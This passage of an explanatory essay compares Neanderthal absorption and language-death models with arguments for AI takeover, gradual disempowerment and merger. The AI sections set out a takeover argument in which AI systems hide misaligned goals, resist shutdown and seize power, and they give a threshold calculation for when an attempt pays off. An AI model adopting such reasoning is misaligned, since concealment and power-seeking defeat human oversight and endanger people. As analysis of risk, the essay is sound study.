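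Such communities did exist. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* describes a late Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin in southern France, nicknamed Thorin, whose population had been genetically isolated for 50,000 years. Modern humans had occupied the same cave for a time about 54,000 years ago. Selection may also bias the evidence, because researchers who look for Neanderthal DNA in bones with a Neanderthal shape are likely to miss people from tribes that had already changed.

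The reply fits less well with the Neanderthals of Belgium and France, who may have lived in large, well-connected groups, according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026). They could still have been isolated from modern humans, but only if the whole network was. If any neighbouring group had taken in modern humans, modern human DNA should have reached the Belgian and French Neanderthals through interbreeding between Neanderthal groups.

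Genomes from people midway through the process are missing too. In the example, a tribe takes about 2,400 years to go from 75% Neanderthal ancestry to 25%. If most tribes went through this stage, some of their members should have left bones. Yet the genomes from this period are all clearly above or below that range.

Genomes from a region where both populations lived for thousands of years, such as the Levant, could show whether the reply is right or the model has failed. If Amadei and colleagues are right, geneticists should find people there with large shares of ancestry from both populations, and the modern human share should rise from older layers to younger ones. Tracts of modern human DNA should vary in length, because newcomers kept arriving. A single mixed family would not be enough evidence, since it could result from one encounter. If the Neanderthals in such a region remained unmixed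 until they vanished, the remaining defence would be that the mixing always happened somewhere else. The team hopes to see a version of the model that includes a map, which would help by predicting where the mixed tribes should be.

### Replacement by migration and chance

The lack of mixture is stronger evidence against the assumption of free mating than against the formula. The Neanderthal share would fall as (1 − χ)ʲ even if residents and newcomers never had children together, provided that each newcomer displaced a resident and that members of both groups had equally many surviving children. The tribe would then change from Neanderthal to modern human without anyone in it having mixed ancestry.

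*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) had already modeled a replacement of this kind. Its units are whole bands of hunter-gatherers. Neanderthal bands fill Europe and the Levant, modern human bands fill Africa, and the two never interbreed. At each step, a random band dies out, and a copy of another random band from the same region takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives and competes for the vacancy on equal terms.

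Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. When a modern human band gains a territory, its descendants have about a 1% chance of eventually occupying all 100, the same chance as any other band's. Most such lines die out, but more bands keep coming from Africa, so modern humans can fail any number of times and start again. The Neanderthals have no reserve outside Europe, so they can't return once they die out. As long as migration goes only one way, their replacement is certain, however rare the migrants are. Population size affects only how long replacement takes. If Europe can hold twice as many bands, it takes about four times as long.

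Kolodny and Feldman also modeled migration in both directions. Replacement is no longer certain in this case, but the larger population has an advantage roughly equal to the square of the ratio of the two sizes. It sends out more migrants, and each enters a smaller population, where a single line can more easily take over by chance. With ten times as many modern human bands as Neanderthal ones, the two species were equally likely to prevail only when each Neanderthal band was 100 times as likely to migrate as each modern human band.

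In a rough test, the model is consistent with the archaeological record. If Europe had 5,000 people in bands of 50, an overlap of 12,000 years would contradict the model only if territories changed hands less than about once every 500 years. If the overlap lasted 5,000 years, territories would have to change hands at least about once every 200 years, which is a stricter requirement but not an absurd one.

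Kolodny and Feldman offer the model as a null hypothesis, a simple explanation against which to test more elaborate ones, and do not believe that the two species were equally fit. They also argue that in populations of hundreds or thousands, chance could outweigh an advantage of 0.1% or perhaps 1%, even one that favoured the Neanderthals. A steady rise in modern human numbers would not be good evidence of superiority, because many of the simulated replacements also look steady, especially near the end. A large early advance that later collapsed would be more informative, since it is very unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage. The people of Ranis, who left no descendants, may be a small example of such an advance.

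"Chance" in this model means only that the next band to disappear is equally likely to be of either species. The equations are the same whether the band starves, scatters or is massacred. The model therefore removes the need to assume that one species was superior, but it has no bearing on whether there was violence.

It also describes extinction without descendants, whereas Amadei and colleagues describe assimilation. Assimilation explains why living people have Neanderthal ancestors, but has trouble explaining why the last Neanderthals had no modern human ancestors. Replacement without interbreeding explains the second fact but not the first. Some early mixing followed by the replacement of whole bands could explain both.

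Models that include competition can produce the same outcome. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* reports on a recent one by the archaeologist Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, who combined climate simulations with records of the animals available in Europe. In their account, Neanderthals had trouble recovering from setbacks once modern humans occupied the territories where Neanderthals would have recovered, and Neanderthal groups lost touch with one another.

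### A simulation that found almost no interbreeding

An earlier model led to a wrong conclusion even though the calculation was careful. Currat and Excoffier (2004), in *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*, divided Europe and its surroundings into cells of 2,500 square kilometres. In their model, modern humans spread cell by cell from the Near East and displaced the Neanderthals because they used local resources better. Currat and Excoffier varied the amount of interbreeding and calculated how much Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA Europeans should have today.

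In the model's basic scenario, even one successful mating for every ten cells, over the whole period of contact, would make 38% of today's mitochondrial DNA Neanderthal. Two matings per cell would raise that to over 95%. The first modern humans in a cell are few, so one Neanderthal woman who joins them contributes a large share of their genes. Her descendants multiply as the cell fills up, and some go on to settle the next cell, where the same thing can happen again.

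None of the mitochondrial DNA collected by then from more than 4,000 Europeans was Neanderthal. Currat and Excoffier concluded that at most 120 successful matings had taken place in all of Europe, and that Neanderthal women and modern human men could almost never have children together. The first Neanderthal nuclear genome, published six years later, showed that they were wrong.

The step from mitochondrial DNA to interbreeding in general was at fault more than the simulation itself. Mitochondrial DNA would not reveal the children of Neanderthal fathers. Currat and Excoffier said they had assumed no bias towards such fathers and that it was difficult to imagine why there would be one. The 2026 work on X chromosomes points to that bias. Currat and Excoffier's low estimate was still partly right, since the simulations by Tsoupas and colleagues also suggest that interbreeding was rare.

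The results also depended heavily on how quickly modern humans filled each new cell. When Currat and Excoffier let them fill it at once, instead of growing from a few founders, two matings per cell left only 5% Neanderthal DNA, and the upper limit on successful matings rose from 120 to about 1,850.

Which population's genes are diluted is just as sensitive to how the model is set up. In this simulation, the invaders' genes are diluted by those of the residents, because small groups of invaders keep absorbing local people as they grow. In the model by Amadei and colleagues, the residents' genes are diluted by those of the invaders. Both results follow from their assumptions, which differ mainly in which population takes people in. The equations cannot establish which population did so in the past.

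### Languages that lose their speakers

A language can disappear even if all its speakers survive and have children. The speakers, or more often their children, switch to a language that is more useful to them. Language loss resembles the absorption model for AI more closely than genetic dilution does, because it results from choices that suit the people who make them.

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, proposed a very simple model of the process. Everyone speaks either language X or language Y, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A fraction *x* of the population speaks X. The status of X, written *s*, is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic opportunities the language offers, and Y has the status 1 − *s*. The fraction *x* then changes at the rate

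dx/dt = c [ (1 − x) xᵃ s − x (1 − x)ᵃ (1 − s) ]

The first term is the flow of people from Y to X. It equals the share of people who speak Y, 1 − *x*, multiplied by the pull of X, which grows with X's share of speakers and its status. The second term is the flow from X to Y. The constant *c* sets the overall speed, and the exponent *a* determines how strongly a language's pull depends on how many people speak it.

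Whether both languages can last depends on *a*. Suppose they have equal status and 30% of people speak X. If *a* is 1, as many people switch to X as leave it, because the minority has fewer people who could leave but each of them feels a proportionally stronger pull. If *a* is 1.31, the majority's pull is more than proportionally stronger, and X loses about 30% more speakers than it gains. X's pull weakens as it shrinks, so the decline continues until nobody speaks it. If *a* is below 1, the majority's pull is less than proportionally stronger, and X recovers.

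Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The exponent averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At that value, the two languages can coexist only at an unstable balance point, and any shift away from it leads to the death of one of them. The position of the balance point depends on status. A language with a status of 0.46 can grow only if more than about 63% of people already speak it. The threshold is 79% at a status of 0.40 and 97% at 0.26. In the four cases that the paper plots, the fitted status of the minority language ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, so a language with low status can decline even where most people still speak it.

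The fit is less impressive than it sounds because each curve has four adjustable numbers and a smooth decline is easy to match. Some of the data are also indirect. For Quechua, in Peru, Abrams and Strogatz reconstructed part of the history from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. Above all, they collected data only on endangered languages. Such data can show that the equation describes decline, but not that two languages never coexist.

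Abrams and Strogatz recognised that bilingual societies exist, but suggested that their two language groups had mostly lived apart until recently, so the competition had only just begun. They also found that a society can stop the weaker language's decline by raising its status as it loses ground, and cited Quebec's policies for French as an example of how this can slow a decline.

### Models with bilingual speakers

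The original model has no bilingual people, so nobody can learn a new language without giving up the old one. In *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010) added a bilingual group and a number *k* for the similarity of the languages. *k* is the probability that a person who leaves the group speaking only one language is replaced by a bilingual person rather than by someone who speaks only the other language.

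With *a* still at 1.31, Mira and colleagues found that both languages can survive if *k* is above about 0.35 and their status is not too unequal. The outcome can also depend on how many people speak each language at the start. In one example, 15% of people speak only Y. Y dies out if 84% speak only X and 1% are bilingual, but survives if 83% speak only X and 2% are bilingual.

Their forecast for Galician, a language of north-western Spain, shows how fragile such results are. In 2010 they estimated its status at 0.26 and its similarity to Spanish at 0.80, which implied that Galician would eventually disappear, though not in this century or the next. In *Modeling the life and death of competing languages from a physical and mathematical perspective*, Seoane and Mira (2017) fitted the same model to a 2008 survey and obtained 0.46 and 0.71, values at which the two languages can coexist indefinitely.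 The change may reflect the method rather than better prospects for Galician, because the new fit used differences between age groups in a single survey and counted as bilingual everyone who did not speak one language exclusively.

In some models, bilingual people do not save the weaker language. Seoane and Mira describe a model by Minett and Wang in which only people who speak a single language attract others to it, and one of the languages always dies. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard later found that both languages can survive if people see bilinguals as representatives of the other language and bilinguals rarely go back to using just one. Being bilingual therefore has to offer some advantage of its own.

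In *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies*, Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco (2021) object that these models treat learning a language and losing one as the same kind of event. Adults who learn a second language seldom forget their first. A language mostly disappears between generations, when bilingual parents pass on only one of their two. In their model, people can learn languages during their lives, but languages are lost only between generations. Bilinguals can also prefer one of their languages to the other.

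This preference can keep a language alive after the last person who speaks only that language has died. In Catalonia and the Basque Country, hardly anyone speaks only Catalan or only Basque, but bilingual people still use these languages. In one of the simulations, the less prestigious language survives in a small bilingual community because its members prefer it. A moderate preference and a language that is easy enough to learn are sufficient for this, even without an exponent below 1.

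Louf and colleagues compared their model with maps of language use they made from Twitter messages sent between 2015 and 2019. The maps show two common patterns: a sharp border between languages, as in Belgium, and thorough mixing, as in Catalonia. The model can produce both as stable states. But the maps cover only five years, so they cannot show that the real patterns are stable.

In a simulation of Belgium, the other language gradually became easier to learn, and the language border dissolved into widespread bilingualism. When learning it gradually became as hard as before, a border formed again, but in a different place. Removing the cause of a change may therefore not undo it.

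The review *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) concluded that researchers still lacked a clear overall picture of when languages coexist. Later models have mostly widened the range of possible outcomes. In simulations in *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025), for example, the numbers of bilingual people and of those who speak only the dominant language can rise and fall in cycles without either group disappearing.

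### Sufficient causes and actual causes

These models are strongest as evidence against claims that something must have been the case. The disappearance of the Neanderthals does not prove that they were inferior, because in the models a band can disappear even when it is equal to its rivals. The models also show that a tribe can be absorbed without its numbers ever falling, so a people cannot rely on a falling population to alert it to its own absorption.

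These models are much weaker as evidence of what did happen, because dilution, random replacement and competition all lead to the same final state. Amadei and colleagues accept this and say that other causes probably contributed in different places and periods. Only evidence of the intermediate stages can distinguish between the explanations. For languages, censuses record these stages in the different answers given by grandparents, parents and children. For the Neanderthals, the dilution model requires a long series of increasingly mixed generations, and geneticists have yet to find any of them.

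## The arguments for AI takeover, gradual disempowerment and merger

A language can die because each family makes a sensible choice about which language to teach its children. The argument for gradual disempowerment is similar, with people making sensible choices to hand over work and decisions to AI. The older argument for takeover depends on AI systems having goals of their own and acting on them. Both arguments concern systems that would outdo people at most kinds of work, so they rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons.

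### The argument for takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the fear of machines taking control to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), building on earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

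1. Companies build AI systems that can plan and carry out long projects, because such systems are useful.
2. Some of these systems acquire goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. More money, computing power and influence would help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue its goal after people switch it off. These systems therefore have a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
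4. While such a system is weak, it cooperates and conceals its goals, because its developers would otherwise retrain or delete it.
5. Once it is likely to succeed, it takes control. People may then die because they are in the way, or because they could still build a rival.

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and having one requires no feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI can behave dangerously without being malevolent, because resources and continued operation can be useful for ordinary tasks. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an extremely capable system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use the matter in their bodies as raw material.

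The most disputed part of the argument is whether training would produce harmful goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system would not automatically care about people. This shows only that harmful goals are possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they are also likely. Their reason is that developers reward an AI system's behaviour during training instead of writing its goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

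Critics reply that counting possible goals proves little. Most arrangements of car parts would not make a working car, but engineers do not assemble cars at random. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system that seeks influence would do well in training, because good performance is a way to obtain influence. But he also notes that training changes systems gradually, so it might instil the intended goal before a system is sophisticated enough to pretend to have it.

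The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined when a system with harmful goals would attempt a takeover. It would have to be able to make plans, act on them and recognise takeover as an option. Its goals would have to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to help achieve them. A system that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. The attempt would also have to look better, by the system's own goals, than continuing to cooperate.

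A simple calculation shows how much this last condition depends on the odds. Suppose that, by the system's goals, a successful takeover has the value S, a failed one has the value F, and the best peaceful alternative has the value B. An attempt is worthwhile only if the probability of success, *p*, is high enough:

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

If an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation at 60, it needs a better than 60% chance of success to prefer attempting a takeover. If it values cooperation at 95, it needs a better than 95% chance. An aversion to lying or killing would raise the threshold further.

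Carlsmith mainly criticizes the classic argument for assuming that an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. If takeover were that easy, *p* would be close to 1, and a system averse to killing could look for a method that avoids it. For systems that might well fail, the details of their goals matter much more. Developers could discourage an attempt by making failure more likely or cooperation more rewarding.

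### The conquest of Mexico as a precedent

Advocates of the takeover argument often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico to show that a small force can defeat a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By August 1521 his side had captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, and Cortés quickly exploited divisions among the people he met.

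The Spaniards owed much of their victory to local allies and disease. Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, joined Cortés, and so did many of the Aztecs' subjects. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of allies. Smallpox had reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition. It killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, while many of the Spaniards were immune.

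In June 1520, before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them, despite the Spaniards' better weapons. Accounts that treat the conquest as a precedent also tend to leave out the expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose earlier expedition had brought the smallpox, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

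Disease has no close equivalent with AI. An AI system might help design a pathogen, but somebody would have to make and release it, whereas smallpox spread without a plan. But not every European conquest depended on disease. In the same period, Portuguese fleets seized ports and controlled sea routes around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans. The Portuguese seldom held much territory inland.

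The role of allies in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is a closer parallel to AI takeover. An AI system without soldiers could offer money, technology or military advice to people who wanted to defeat a rival, and the result would at first look like an ordinary conflict between humans. The Tlaxcalans had their own good reasons for helping Cortés and kept special privileges under Spanish rule, but they did not get to decide what replaced the Aztec empire. Many people survived the conquest and had descendants, and more than 1.5 million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

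### Trade, avoidance and indifference

Conquest is only one way that powerful agents with conflicting goals deal with each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps them catch rodents. People keep bees for pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. Rival companies, and even criminal gangs, often divide up a market because fighting over it would leave them worse off. Some critics of the takeover argument therefore expect AI systems to trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. They accept that greater capability would make it easier for AI systems to destroy humanity, but point out that it would also make trade and avoidance easier.

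The objection works best while the two sides have comparable power. Trade requires the weaker side to have something the stronger side cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Indifference can also be deadly, as it was for many rainforest species whose habitat people cleared for farmland. The examples of coexistence come from surviving species, which makes coexistence look safer than it was.

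AI systems might also find humans hard to ignore, at least at first, because humans own the chips and power stations the systems need and could build a competing system.

Even if the critics are right, peaceful coexistence could leave people with little control. Some critics accept that the outcome might resemble domestication but argue that it need not be a catastrophe, since a house cat no longer has to search for food. But the cat's owner decides where it lives and whether it can breed. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of disempowerment.

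### Earlier accounts of a slow loss of control

Writers on AI risk contrasted sudden and slow catastrophes before Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes one future in which humanity goes out "with a whimper" and another in which it goes out "with a bang".

In one possible future, people gradually lose control by optimising what they can measure. A police force can use trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder for the force to tell whether it is preventing crime. As AI becomes better at hitting measurable targets, the force might learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies and legislatures would face similar temptations. For a while people could notice the problem and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complex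 for them to correct. Many would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. In a second possible future, AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful at first, then stop cooperating during a crisis from which people cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with.

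Kasirzadeh's scenario unfolds at a similar pace to the absorption model but ends differently, because institutions eventually break down. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may keep working, perhaps better than ever, while serving people less and less.

### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025; the longer version of their conference paper) starts from the implicit influence people have because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, ideas need people to believe and repeat them, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can meet these needs instead, that influence weakens, even if no law changes.

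Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money by working, and firms make what those people want to buy. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns or controls the AI, and firms have less reason to serve everyone else. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them. Strikes put little pressure on an employer that can replace the strikers with AI. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon make worthless, so people can start to depend on AI before it can do the job.

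Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety, because they could later collapse. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. As long as some essential tasks still require people, cheaper machine work elsewhere makes those tasks more valuable. As automation nears completion, too many workers compete for the few tasks left.

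According to the argument about culture, ideas and customs spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins the people who hold it usually declines with them. This has limited the damage ideologies can do. AI systems could produce, pass on and respond to ideas themselves, so harmful ideas could spread without depending on healthy human communities.

An early example of behaviour passing between AI systems is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that culture can spread without them.

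States depend on people for money and obedience. Officials can apply a bad law leniently, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even dictators need enough people to staff the police. Automated police and armies would remove much of this restraint on state power. AI could also make laws so complex that citizens need AI to understand them.

The three processes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades, and favourable laws then increase their profits. A remedy in one area can create a problem in another. People who have lost their jobs depend on the state's goodwill if it supports them, and a state that restricts harmful AI-generated content gains power over what people hear.

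*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats social media as proof that this has already started, and states that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The only source it cites for these large claims is a 2014 essay on the relevance of algorithms. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture does not need to come first, because the pressure to automate affects culture, the economy and the state at once.

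### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a country's government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It can spend 100 million on a training college whose graduates earn more and pay an extra 10 million a year in tax, so the college pays for itself in ten years. Then AI takes over the graduates' work. The college brings in no extra tax, but a power station for data centres does, because the government now taxes the profits of AI companies. A finance minister who cares only about revenue will choose the power station. Education, health and roads may all lose funding in the same way.

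The government can at first make up for this with a generous basic income. Citizens still vote, but they can no longer withhold their labour or the tax on it. Politicians rely on AI to draft laws and advise on their effects. If people protest, the government needs fewer human police to keep order, so there are fewer officers who might refuse. A later government could cut the basic income at little risk to itself.

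Oil states provide some evidence for this. Political scientists call countries "rentier states" if they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and the governments of these countries tend to be less answerable to the public. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison but adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia, where oil money has paid for public services and many government jobs. Saudi Arabia's actual situation illustrates the argument better than poverty would, because its citizens are fairly prosperous but do not elect their national government.

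Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and a strong democracy. It was already democratic when it found the oil, which suggests that the order matters. The same paper calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to introduce one. Such a tax could pay for a basic income, but it would make the government dependent on AI revenue. The tax would protect citizens only if they kept enough political power to decide how the government spent the money.

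The people of such a country would not necessarily be poor. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people keeping or even increasing their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose that people receive all of a country's income at first, and that their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. Their living standards would rise steadily, and after 50 years they would be 2.7 times as rich, but they would receive only about 2% of all income.

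In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to this if AI operations compete with people for land and energy. As a hypothetical example, if the price of those necessities rose by 4% a year while human incomes grew by 2%, people could afford about 60% less of them after 50 years, no matter how cheap entertainment and advice became. People's incomes can therefore rise while they lose access to the things they need to live.

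A similar distinction applies to culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and larger audiences but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, would prevent this by noticing the danger, warning its users and helping them respond. But a warning does not change anyone's incentives. Suppose a factory owner asks a loyal AI adviser whether to replace the staff. The adviser explains that people will lose influence if every firm does so, but that this firm will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. The owner may believe both statements and still replace the staff to avoid bankruptcy.

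AI advisers would be more useful if they could help thousands of owners, workers and governments reach an agreement and enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests and better tools for collective bargaining. But they think aligning individual systems is not enough, since each may serve its own user well while the overall result serves nobody. Much would depend on whether ordinary people had advisers as capable as those of large companies, and whether they could agree on a response while they still had some leverage.

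Another objection is that people would lose power but need not be harmed by it. The English aristocracy lost much of its power to industrialists during the nineteenth century, yet many aristocrats went on living comfortably, and most other people eventually benefited. Similarly, humans might live much as retired people do now, owning land and shares, trading with AI systems and relying on the protection of the law. Some who make this argument add that AI systems may have interests that count morally, in which case a smaller share of power for humans need not be a loss overall.

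The example of the aristocracy does not clearly support either side. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who uses it to show that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. Aristocrats also had protections that people might lack in an economy run by AI. They could marry into industrial families or take up a profession, and the new economy still produced the food and housing they needed. The people who enforced their property rights were also human. Retired people are safe partly because voters and officials expect to grow old themselves, a reason that would not apply to AI systems because they will not become human. The objection shows that losing relative power can be harmless, as long as those who hold power continue to respect the rights of those who have lost it.

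Other critics doubt that the change would be as fast or as complete as the argument suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species.

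Slow change would give people time to respond, but it would not by itself alter the direction. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden jump in capability, and it has no deadline. Slow institutions can make it worse, because employers already face taxes and safety rules when they use human workers, and may face few when they use AI until regulators catch up. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of institutions and a society that can better withstand shocks, rather than relying on slowness alone.

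Whether slow institutions preserve human control also depends on what the people in them do. A hospital might for decades require a doctor to sign every treatment decision. The rule preserves human control if the doctor has the time and skill to disagree with the AI, but a doctor who signs two hundred decisions an hour keeps a job without controlling the treatment.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AI with general human-level abilities would lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, states will still need human officials, who can refuse an order or interpret it mercifully. That would weaken the argument about the state more than the argument about the economy, because companies could automate most work even if ministries could not.

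Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Textile workers in England smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on how AI is used. Such resistance could slow or reverse the handover. The European Union, which has stronger protections for workers, might also follow a different path from the United States or China.

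These points count against a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment. They are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to make protest less effective, and countries that hold back on AI to fall behind those that don't. But if governments used automated force against large protest movements, people would be losing control through force as well as through dependence and habit.

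### Merger as a third position

Some technologists hope to avoid both takeover and displacement by joining humans with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that microscopic robots will connect human brains to computers during the 2030s. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to help people keep pace with AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that a merger was probably the best outcome available, and suggested that it had already begun with phones and social media.

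Brain implants are still far from this goal. Neuralink placed its first implant in a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a computer cursor by thought. Later that year, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that its implant had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. Such devices pick up signals from a very small part of the brain to restore a lost ability, and they do not give anyone the reasoning ability of an AI system.

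A faster connection between the brain and a computer might not help much either. The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025) that people's deliberate behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. If thinking itself is that slow, most of the extra capacity would go unused.

Critics therefore expect the human part of a merged mind to shrink to a tiny fraction. If the brain and the machine contribute equally at first, and the machine's capability doubles every year while the brain's stays the same, the human share after *n* years is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), or about 3% after five years and 0.1% after ten. The human part would become negligible without anyone removing it, as happens in genetic dilution.

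However, a small part of a system can still control it, as a driver supplies almost none of a car's power but decides where it goes. A small human part could remain in charge if the rest of the system reliably carried out its decisions, which again depends on alignment. Competition would make this hard to maintain, because a merged person who stopped to consult a slow biological brain would lose business to one who let the machine decide.

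Another proposed route is to copy a human mind into a computer. The economist Robin Hanson imagines the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as a related case. In his scenario, the copies work too fast for ordinary people to keep up, and competition fills the economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals, while most people have no copies at all. Bostrom considers a bleaker possibility, a growing civilisation in which nobody is conscious any more, which he calls a "Disneyland with no children".

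The closest thing to merger today is people and AI assistants working together in offices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with such teams before they compete with AI on its own. If the teams outperform people working alone but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while still being credited to people. Merger would then be a stage of gradual disempowerment rather than a way to avoid it.

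### From dependence to takeover

Dependence could also make a takeover much easier. Under the earlier calculation, a system that needs a 60% chance of success would not attempt a takeover if its chance were 10%. If people then let AI run power grids, banks and weapons, its chance might rise to 70%, making an attempt worthwhile even though the system's goals had not changed.

The bang in Christiano's essay follows this pattern. Systems that seek influence begin by providing useful services and sensible advice, so they look much like systems that do what people want. People repair the damage from occasional failures, such as an automated company running off with its customers' money. If they do this well, they may never get a warning serious enough to make them depend less on these systems. Eventually a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail together.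 Other systems that seek influence no longer expect people to regain control, so they stop cooperating, and the failure spreads.

Christiano expects takeover to be most likely in a world where very few humans understand the most important fields, according to his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that humans would eventually be unable to reverse the handover, because they would have no alternative to the AI systems and the systems could stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki also give human dependence as one reason an off switch may not be enough. For example, a government can shut down the software that runs its hospitals and food supply only if it has another way to run them.

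A takeover of this kind need not involve visible violence. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens, and whose attempts to respond fail for the same reason. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that such descriptions can mislead readers into thinking force plays no part. He argued that the AI systems must already control most of the world's effective military power, because otherwise humans could defeat them and take back control. The systems could have gained that power without fighting if competing governments had automated their own armies.

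## Experiments on people who use AI and on AI systems

People can take work back from AI only if somebody still knows how to do it. Several research teams have tested whether AI help weakens that knowledge. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then take the AI away and compare the two groups. Other teams test whether AI systems break rules or act against their instructions.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

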